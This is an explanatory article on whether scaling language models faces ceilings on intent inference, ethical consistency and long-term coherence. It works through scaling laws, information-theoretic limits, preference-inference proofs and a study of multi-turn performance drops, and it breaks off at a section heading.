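# Does scaling language models hit a ceiling on intent inference, ethical consistency and long-term coherence?

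## What would it mean for scaling to hit a ceiling?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. Developers have made these models more capable largely by scaling them, which means increasing the number of adjustable values in the model, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training, while keeping the basic method the same. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. A ceiling is a level of some ability that models could not exceed through further scaling of the same kind. The abilities at issue are intent inference (working out what a person wants), ethical consistency (judging like cases alike) and long-term coherence (staying the same, well-informed assistant over long tasks and across conversations).

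### From text prediction to an assistant

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes each phase of the standard training pipeline, which begins with pretraining. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, often trillions of them, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in it. The model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, and this limit is its context window.

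A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which may not be what its user wants. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, responded with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. That is a reasonable guess at how a web page full of such requests would continue. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training, began to explain the moon landing.

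Developers call the further training post-training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors for the post-training described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Next they ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, GPT-3 produced answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

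Where software can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can reward correctness directly instead of using the human rankings. This training has produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. At first it added little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning behind one early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, but also reports that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3. Developers then wrap the finished model in ordinary code, called the harness, which assembles prompts, runs tools such as web search and tracks the state of a task.

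### The scaling law

Pretraining is the stage that researchers can forecast best. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can know for certain which word follows "she ordered a". A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents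 α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original constants fitted them poorly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the unrounded constants, its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Making both the model and its training text ten times larger would take about a hundred times the compute and lower the predicted loss to 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032, or about 1.89. This would remove more than half of the loss that scaling could remove, but only about 4% of the total loss.

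E measures how unpredictable the text is, which is different from the ceiling everyone is arguing about. (The simpler power laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had no such term, so under them loss would keep falling toward zero.) A model whose loss had come very close to E might be excellent at reading an unclear request or still rather poor at it, and we can't tell which from the formula.

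### Why lower loss does not settle what a model can do

One reason is that the loss is an average over all the training text, and unclear requests and moral dilemmas are a small part of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model whose average performance improves smoothly may still fail badly on rare cases where safety is at stake.

Even on simple tests, the link between loss and score is loose. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely results on individual questions tracked training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On a benchmark of science questions, the probability a model gave to the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share of questions above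 that threshold fell to 40% when they measured this probability relative to the wrong answers on offer. A model picks the right option only if it gives that option more probability than each wrong one, and the scaling law does not predict how much probability the wrong ones receive.

The curves for individual tasks come in many shapes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance went up and down, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or fell as models got better at prediction. These irregular curves are weaker evidence for ceilings than they may seem, because a curve's shape can depend on how the task is set up and scored. The same test of common sense gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that differed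 in details such as the number of answer choices. Van Duijn and colleagues note that some sudden jumps also disappear when researchers replace all-or-nothing scoring with a graded measure.

The loss still matters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, whatever their size. So lower loss does bring changes in ability, but researchers often cannot predict which ones.

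### The three abilities

Suppose someone pastes a four-page report into a chat window and types "make this shorter for Maria". The request is underspecified because it leaves out information the assistant needs, such as how short the text should be and whether Maria is the finance director or a new trainee. Intent inference means using the words and the situation to work out what the user wants. The report may contain clues, and if it doesn't, the assistant can ask.

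To test a model's ethical consistency, suppose a man asks it whether he should tell a friend that her fiancé has gambling debts. He learned of the debts in confidence, the couple will sign a mortgage on Friday, and the friend is recovering from an operation. Thoughtful people will weigh the promise, the approaching harm and the friend's health differently. A consistent model gives the same verdict, whether right or wrong, when the facts come in a different order, or when the friend is a man and the debts are his fiancée's.

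A parent tells an assistant on Monday that her daughter cannot eat nuts, and a week later asks it for a birthday cake recipe. If the assistant has long-term coherence, the recipe will contain no nuts, and the assistant will keep the same persona, meaning the character, values and manner it showed before. Within one session, a single continuous conversation or run of work, the remark about nuts may still be inside the context window. A new session starts with a fresh context, which includes the remark only if a memory system, software that stores notes from earlier sessions, adds it. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on long conversations, notes that within a single interaction, once the history outgrows the window, the system has to cut it, summarise it or fetch parts of it from storage. Adding parameters does not by itself do any of these things.

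### Three kinds of ceiling claim

People who say that models "will never" manage such things may mean quite different things by it, and different evidence bears on each.

**Impossibility** means that no system could do the task, whatever its size or design. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that no model can make up for information missing from its input, though some of that gap closes when someone adds the context. Only a proof can establish impossibility, however many failures are observed, and its assumptions must hold for the systems people use. One working system is enough to refute the claim. For example, the words "for Maria" do not determine which Maria is meant, and no amount of training changes that, but an assistant that can ask the user or look in their address book has more information.

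**Saturation.** Here the claim is that the curve flattens out below the level people need. Khatri and colleagues give this a precise form for reinforcement learning. With the letters slightly changed, their formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R(C) is the share of problems that the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, k sets how steep the climb is, and R_max is the ceiling. In experiments on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters, making the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precise raised the fitted R_max from 0.52 to 0.61, so the lower ceiling was a limit of the training method rather than of the model.

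Ceilings are also hard to see before a model reaches them. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau typically appears only late in training, far beyond the compute budgets of most projects. A formula in which performance keeps rising with the logarithm of compute fitted the same measurements about as well as one with a plateau. Averages can also hide a ceiling on individual questions. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that about a third of the questions stayed wrong at every size tested. It also found that the error floor fitted to a whole task can be close to zero even when a few of its questions are never answered correctly.

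A convincing case for saturation would therefore need models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, measured scores that level off rather than a projection that they will, and an analysis of results on individual questions. A larger model from the same recipe that scored above the supposed plateau would refute it. A single failure by a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, cannot show that performance has stopped improving with scale, because it is only one data point.

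Scaling could hit a ceiling because training has the **wrong target**. If training rewards something other than the ability in question, more training improves that other thing. Ouyang and colleagues argued in 2022 that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making a model larger does not in itself make it better at following them. Their best evidence is that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The two models had the same architecture, so the change of target outweighed a hundredfold difference in size. The contractors were judging the quality that training rewarded, but others who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

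Stronger support comes from tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Ameya Prabhu, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM that on such tasks scale "makes the problem far worse". In one of them, hindsight neglect, the prompt gives examples of sensible bets that won and foolish bets that lost, then asks whether it was right to take a sensible bet that lost. Models trained with little compute did about as well as chance, and those trained with more did worse than chance, apparently because they had picked up the misleading pattern in the examples. Such declines may not be permanent, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues mention that performance on some tasks later improves again with scale.

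Researchers can test a wrong-target claim by holding model size fixed and changing what the model is rewarded for in training. If the ability improves sharply, the original target was the problem. If the ability stays the same, or if it had already been rising steadily with pretraining alone, that is evidence against the claim. The claim implies that changing the target is the remedy, but the new target can also be wrong. In RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues ran it, people compared answers to one prompt at a time. Moral consistency is a relation between answers to different prompts, so those comparisons don't measure it.

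### Why "scale alone" is the narrower claim

Many critics doubt that scaling alone is enough. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued in 2024 that scaling laws cover only next-word prediction and saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence. Peiyang Song, co-author of a 2026 review of reasoning failures, told Live Science in *'Not how you build a digital mind'* that scale alone is unlikely to fix them all. In the same article, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute goes further, arguing that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has reached its limits. On the other side, forecasters such as Leopold Aschenbrenner project past trends forward, and some developers expect new training methods and tools to solve the problems that scaling does not.

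The word "alone" matters because hardly anyone now uses a model that has only been through pretraining. A 2026 assistant combines pretraining with RLHF, training on checkable problems, tools and often a memory system. If it handles the request about Maria well, that is evidence against the claim that language models cannot. It does not show that scale was responsible, because the assistant differs from its predecessors in too many other ways. To show that, researchers need models that differ only in scale. Similarly, even if someone proved that scale alone will never produce an assistant that remembers the nut allergy, the parent's assistant might still remember it because its developers had added a file of notes.

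The line between scaling and adopting a new method is not perfectly sharp. Introducing a method is not scaling in the ordinary sense, but putting more compute into it afterwards is, and developers now do this with reinforcement learning.

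## Do mathematical proofs show that larger models must fall short?

Several recent papers offer proofs that language models will keep making some errors however large they become. The proofs most relevant to intent inference rest on the simple idea that a model can't use information it never receives. More general arguments draw on the theory of computation or the shallow slopes of scaling laws, but their relevance to intent, ethics or coherence is much less clear.

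### Information that the model never receives

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that neither larger models nor better training can by themselves close the gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. They divide a model's job into inference, which is working out what the user wants, and execution, which is doing it:

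P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C), added up over all possible intents I

C is the context, meaning the whole conversation so far, and R is a response. P(I | C) is the probability that the model assigns to intent I given C, and P(R | I) is the probability that it produces R given intent I. The formula assumes that the conversation affects the response only through the intent. This is an approximation, because a long, muddled conversation might also make a model worse at a task even when it has inferred the intent correctly.

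The next step uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a given conversation, the uncertainty about the intent is

H = −Σ P(I | C) · log₂ P(I | C)

and H(I | C) is the average of this over conversations. It is zero if the conversation settles the intent, and one bit if two intents are equally likely. People leave things out when they write, and different intents can lead them to write the same words, so H(I | C) stays above zero. Liu and colleagues point out that the missing bits are "simply absent" from the conversation. No amount of processing can put them back.

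A model in this position defaults to what people usually mean. According to Liu and colleagues, scaling "only sharpens this prior" because it makes the model better at modelling the average user, but not the particular person typing. They propose adding that person's history, because the conversation and history together leave much less uncertainty than the conversation alone.

### A worked example

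Take the user who pasted in a report and typed "make this shorter for Maria". Maria could be the finance director, who wants half a page, or the new trainee, who needs two pages with the terms explained. Imagine that 70% of the people who would send exactly this message with this report mean the director, and 30% mean the trainee. The entropy is

−0.7 · log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 · log₂ 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits

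If an assistant chooses the director with probability q, it is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q = 1, where it equals 70%, so no assistant that has only this text can do better, whatever its size. An assistant that always chooses the director, and writes a good summary 95% of the time when it has the right Maria, will succeed in 66.5% of cases. Flawless writing would raise that only to 70%.

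By the same calculation, a model that picks each reading as often as people mean it (q = 0.7) is right 58% of the time. Sharpening the model until it always picks the likelier reading raises that to 70%, but for users who mean the trainee, success falls from 30% to zero. Liu and colleagues' claim that sharpening makes the mismatch worse is therefore true only for that minority, not for users as a whole.

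If the assistant can see the user's earlier messages about Maria, and they were mostly about budgets, the odds might move to 95 to 5 in favour of the director. That cuts the entropy to 0.29 bits, and the best possible guesser is right 95% of the time. The assistant could also ask which Maria the user means, and a truthful answer would bring the entropy to zero.

### When a question is worth its cost

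Questions take up the user's time, so an assistant that always asked would be tiresome. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a rule from decision theory: ask only if the expected improvement in the result is greater than the cost of the question. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, w the cost of acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a question that would settle the matter. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, so the assistant should ask when

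c < (1 − p)w

Suppose a wrong summary wastes ten minutes and answering a question takes one. If the assistant's best guess has a 70% chance of being right, guessing wastes three minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 95%, guessing wastes half a minute on average, so the assistant should write the summary without asking.

Whether the assistant should ask a question depends on the stakes and on how much the answer would help, as well as on uncertainty. If the request were to delete Maria's old files and a mistake would lose a day's work (480 minutes), guessing at 95 to 5 would lose 24 minutes on average, so a one-minute question would be worth asking. The entropy is 0.29 bits, the same as in the earlier case. If the answer would only raise the chance of being right from p to p′, asking is worthwhile when c < (p′ − p)w, where c is the time the question takes and w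 is the time a mistake would lose. If the answer cannot change what the assistant does, p′ = p and the question is never worth asking, however uncertain the assistant is.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds an assistant around this comparison. The model drafts several possible questions and answers, estimates the value of the best question and the best answer, and asks only if the question's value is higher. Scaling may well improve those estimates. The entropy argument doesn't account for this, because it assumes the model can only guess and can't obtain more text.

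### What the entropy argument leaves open

A human assistant who saw only that message and that report would also be right at most 70% of the time, so the bound comes from the message and isn't specific to language models. People in offices do better because they know which Maria is which, or because they ask. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) explains when people ask in terms of expected regret, which is how much they stand to lose by acting on what they know now.

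Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, proved a version that covers every possible reader of the text, including a perfect learner with unlimited training data. They give mathematical form to an older worry. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated it with an octopus that taps an undersea cable and picks up two people's messages, but never sees the world they are talking about. Cheng and Cotterell write M for the meaning, U for the utterance and C for everything else, including who is speaking and what came before:

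H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C), which they take to be small because people mostly understand each other, is the ambiguity that remains for someone who knows the whole situation. I(M; C | U) is the information about the meaning that the situation adds to the words. Their theorem turns the sum of these two terms into a limit on accuracy. If the words fit four meanings equally well, the uncertainty is two bits and the limit is 25%. They analyse only single messages in one direction, so the theorem doesn't cover a listener who can reply.

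The limit also moves when someone adds context. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates resolvable context, such as Maria's job, from subjective context, such as which of two story endings is better, where there is no fixed value anyone could supply. Adding resolvable context raises the ceiling on reliability, but Majumdar proves that no added context can close the subjective gap. The ceiling is the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input removes, not a success rate. If the director and the trainee were equally common overall, and every message left odds of 70 to 30 in favor of one of them, the ceiling would be only 12%, although the best guesser would still be right 70% of the time.

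As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the leading models now get similar scores. Their top scores are nearly perfect in mathematics, but most are well below the maximum in creative writing. A subjective gap would explain that pattern, but so would disagreement among graders.

The minimum possible error can also be above zero and still be very small. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats the prompt as a channel of limited capacity and proves that some error remains whenever different tasks produce the same prompt. In its example, a patient's pain has a true severity between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. All severities within the same tenth produce the same number, so the model's best guess is the middle of that tenth, and the typical error is 0.1/√12, or about 0.03. If patients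 with the same severity already differ by about 0.1 in the treatment they need, the coarse scale raises a perfect model's typical error from 0.100 to 0.104. The patient could also reduce the error by adding detail, such as "between seven and eight, worse at night". The paper suggests that images and external memory may lower the minimum error as well.

A similar theorem applies to safety rules. If a rule stops a model from estimating the chance of an emergency at more than 60%, the model will underestimate the risk to a patient whose true chance is 90%, no matter how large the model is. But developers wrote the rule and can change it.

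The biggest gap in the argument is that it doesn't show how close present models are to the bound. H(I | C) depends on how often people mean each thing, and a model may assign quite different probabilities. Its average loss in predicting what users meant equals H(I | C) plus a penalty for having the wrong probabilities. In Maria's case, a model that gave each reading 50% would have a loss of 1 bit, made up of 0.88 bits of entropy and a penalty of 0.12 bits. The entropy corresponds to E in the scaling law, and the penalty to the terms that shrink as models grow. Scaling can reduce the penalty, but the proof doesn't establish how large it is.

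For the same reason, the best guess depends on the people who would have written this exact conversation, so "the average user" is too loose a description of what a larger model learns to fit. Someone who uses accounting jargon throughout probably means a different Maria from someone who misspells "invoice". A larger model may pick up more such clues, and the entropy argument doesn't rule that out.

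Liu and colleagues set out to explain why models perform worse in tests where a request arrives in pieces. Missing information doesn't explain this drop either. They write that the model in these tests "usually has access to the raw information", so H(I | C) should be close to zero by the last turn.

Researchers would have to vary the method as well as the size to find out whether a plateau is the true bound. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) suggests that an irreducible limit becomes more plausible if well-chosen, structurally different methods converge on the same floor over a long range of budgets. If a different method gets below the plateau, the plateau was a bottleneck rather than the true bound.

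### Can behaviour reveal what a person wants?

An assistant with a long record of someone's behaviour can use what the person does as evidence, as well as what they ask for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants, even for an observer who knows what that person would do in every situation.

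They model a person as having two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns these wants into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. The resulting behaviour is the policy π, and a pair (p, R) explains it if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that ignores R and always produces π. For example, if a man files his tax return late every year, his behaviour fits equally well with wanting to file on time but putting it off, not caring, or wanting the fine and pursuing it with perfect skill. An assistant that picks the wrong explanation can do real damage. Using an earlier result, they also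 show that whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the evidence is at least half of the worst shortfall possible.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest story, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair (p, R), and they find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

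- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the option they like least.

A short program can build any of these directly from π. Every sensible explanation (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite but has a planner that works against those wants. The two reversals cancel, so the counterpart produces the same behaviour, and its program is about as long.

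They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. One reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify human biases in fine detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. But those details show up in behaviour, so any program that reproduces the behaviour must contain them in some form. If brains combine wants with imperfect reasoning, the sensible explanation could be among the shortest, but its mirror image would be almost as short.

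People face the same problem with each other and mostly overcome it. We assume that others achieve their goals more often than chance would predict, that they usually mean what they say, and that someone who slips on ice did not want to fall. These ordinary assumptions are enough to dismiss the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They call such assumptions "normative assumptions", argue that humans must share some of them, and write that their result is "no reason for despair".

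A language model can pick up such assumptions from its training text, which is full of people explaining one another's wants and mistakes. But even if a model perfectly predicted what people say about their wants, its developers would still have to decide whether it should take them at their word. They make that decision in post-training, for instance when they reward answers that people prefer. The theorem therefore supports the claim that training needs the right target better than it supports a limit on what larger models can do.

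### Proofs that every model makes mistakes

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, set out much more general limits. They begin with the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others, and which *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) had already applied to language models. List every model in some family and every possible input, and write down each model's answers:

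| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Right answer | no | yes | no |

The last row gives the right answers for an invented task. The answer to input 0 is the opposite of model 0's, the answer to input 1 is the opposite of model 1's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list, including the larger ones, therefore gets at least one answer wrong.

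Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their proof guarantees only one failure per model. On input k, the correct answer is defined to differ from that of model number k mod (k + 1), which is always model k. This is easily fixed by taking the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that each one comes up infinitely often. A further theorem concerns the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever finish running. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a list of corrections would solve the problem completely, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

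A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail extremely rarely in use. Suppose users send input 1 half of the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, and each later input half as often as the one before. A model that fails on every input after the twentieth would then fail about once in a million requests. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that the probability of failure can come as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough good data and a suitable training method. They also proved a stronger form of the infinite-failure theorem, which is compatible with this result. Reaching a low failure rate may require far more data than anyone could collect, since their theorem assumes nothing about the structure of language. In that case, the limit would come from a shortage of data rather than from the diagonal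 argument.

The invented task also has no practical use. It consists of contradicting each model on a list, and nothing connects the inputs on which those models fail with unclear requests. Any list that a computer can generate leaves out some programs, and a program outside the list can do the invented task perfectly.

The argument can't rule out ethical consistency either. A program that answers "tell her" to every question about the friend and her fiancé's debts gives the same verdict however the question is worded, so perfect consistency is possible, although this program would be useless. Being both consistent and sensible is harder, and these proofs do not address it. The argument also can't rule out keeping a persona, because even a very simple program can show the same manner every time.

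One of their results does relate to memory. A model given many unrelated yes-or-no facts has to memorise each one separately, because none helps predict another, and the number of training examples it needs grows faster than the number of facts. The daughter's nut allergy is a fact of this sort. No amount of training on other families would reveal it, but a memory system can store it in one line.

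A system with a fixed number of bits also can't store an endless history, but a context window of a million tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold up to about 17 million bits. A system of that size must eventually drop some information, but the mathematics doesn't require it to drop an important detail such as an allergy.

### The small-exponent argument

Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that raising these models to the reliability science requires is "intractable by any reasonable measure", because their error falls too slowly as resources grow. If a model's error shrinks as 1/N^α, where N is the amount of some resource, then cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times as much of it. Random sampling methods in physics have α = 1/2, so they need a hundred times as much, which physicists already consider slow. For language models,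 Coveney and Succi take α = 0.1 as a generous figure, based on scaling laws from 2020, so a tenfold cut takes ten billion times the resources. For computing power the exponent is 0.05, so the same cut takes 10²⁰ times as much.

Coveney and Succi question whether anyone could supply the resources to keep scaling. Despite their paper's title, they don't show that scaling has a ceiling. They define a wall as the point where extra resources make the results worse, and they describe scaling as "wall-free, for now".

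The exponents they use come from formulas without the floor E. Fits that include it, like the one by Besiroglu and colleagues, give exponents more than three times as large. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that this changes little. As a model grows, the floor makes up a growing share of its total loss, so the total falls ever more slowly and its effective exponent approaches zero. They repeat that at an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources.

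They are right about the total loss. For Chinchilla, the hundredfold increase in compute worked out earlier corresponds to an effective exponent of only 0.01. But a nearly perfect model would also have a tiny exponent, because it would have almost no avoidable loss left. A tiny exponent therefore doesn't show whether a model is an excellent predictor or a poor one that is hardly improving. Halving Chinchilla's total loss is impossible at any scale, because the floor alone is more than half of it.

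A more sensible target is to cut the avoidable part tenfold. On the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, this takes roughly 700 times the parameters and 500 times the data, or about 360,000 times the compute, which is far below 10²⁰ but still enormous. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a theoretical exponent of 0.5 for data, which would allow somewhat more efficient scaling. Succi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They use a rule that sets the exponent at about 4 divided by the number of independent ways the data vary. For language they put that number at around 100, which gives an exponent of about 0.04.

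Even if scaling takes as many resources as Coveney and Succi think, their argument concerns the average loss on text. They call this loss a "pseudo-metric", because slightly wrong predictions of the next word often do no harm, and they leave reasoning models out of their analysis. In Maria's case, the best guesser is right 70% of the time, however low its loss on other text. A model could also judge the case of the fiancé's debts the same way in every wording while predicting web pages no better than Chinchilla does, though the exponents don't show how likely that is.

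## Why do models do worse when a request arrives in pieces?

People often leave details out of their first message and supply them as the conversation goes on. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found that 15 language models scored 39% lower on average on the same tasks when the details arrived one at a time instead of all at once. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and the models it covers, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. It still won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. According to *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026), the award committee discussed the models' age but thought the conclusions still held for newer ones. Later experiments have tested whether they do, and some bear directly on whether the drop reflects a ceiling.

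### Cutting a request into pieces

Laban and colleagues took tasks that already had a scoring method and cut each instruction into pieces, which they call shards. The first shard states the goal, and each later one adds a single piece of information. In the paper's first version, Laban and Hayashi (2025) illustrate this with a school problem about a boy called Jay. In slightly different words, its five shards are:

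1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, then plays the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. If the tested model asks how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user tells it. The tested model gets no warning that details are missing. After each reply, software checks whether the model has offered an answer and, if so, scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. The researchers reviewed several hundred conversations by hand and found that errors in the simulation had hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

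They compared this condition, called SHARDED, with two others. In FULL, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In CONCAT, it gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. If rewording the instruction had lost something important, scores in CONCAT would fall too.

There were six tasks and about 600 instructions. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, which made over 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, got these scores out of 100:

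| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Call software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarise about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The other models show a similar pattern. SHARDED scored below FULL in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Command-A, whose captions scored 0.2 points higher in SHARDED. The 39% drop is relative, meaning that models kept an average of 61% of their FULL score when the request came in pieces.

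The scoring favours SHARDED, because a model can make an attempt at every turn and the software counts the best one. In the other two conditions, it gets only one attempt.

### Good runs and bad runs

A lower average could mean that models had lost the ability to do the task, or that they had become erratic. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues looked at the ten scores a model got on the same instruction. They call the 90th percentile of those scores the model's aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability.

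They give the example of a model that always solves nine instructions out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its average is 90. Suppose the average falls to 60. If the model now always solves six instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude has dropped to 60 and its unreliability is still zero. If it solves the same nine instructions as before, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90 and its unreliability has risen from zero to 90.

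The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112% from FULL to SHARDED. The typical gap between a good run and a bad run on the same instruction was about 50 points. These measures are coarse on pass-or-fail tasks, where a model that solves an instruction in five runs out of ten gets the maximum for both aptitude and unreliability. But they show that models could often complete a task from its pieces in one run and then failed at it in another.

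Making the output less random didn't fix this. Developers can lower a setting called temperature so that a model nearly always picks the most likely next token. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points in FULL but still about 30 in SHARDED. A tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### How an early answer misleads

By the fourth turn of the snowball problem, the simulated user has told the model that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The obvious answer is 60/20 = 3 hours. The software marks this wrong, but the simulated user seldom says so and instead adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. At 8 melted an hour, the pile grows by only 12 an hour, so the right answer is 60/12 = 5 hours.

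A model that starts again from the facts should get this easily. A model that tries to repair its earlier answer might reason that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, that replacing them takes 24/20 = 1.2 hours, and that Jay therefore needs 4.2 hours. Each of those steps looks sensible. But another 9.6 snowballs melt while he makes the replacements, and replacing those takes 0.48 hours, during which still more melt. The repairs reach the right answer only if they go on forever:

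3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + … = 3/(1 − 0.4) = 5

The conversation logs are consistent with this explanation. On the Python and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The other four tasks don't allow this comparison because models nearly always answered at once. The correlation may not be causal, since some problems may both prompt early guesses and be harder.

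Answers also grew as conversations went on, as if models were adding to old drafts instead of replacing them. Even working Python functions were 27% longer in SHARDED than in FULL. In the summarising task, models neglected documents from the middle of the conversation. By the eighth turn, 20% of their citations were to documents from that turn, and only 8% were to documents from the second.

The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got worse by about as much as the other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which a model may later confuse with what the user asked for.

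### The missing facts do arrive

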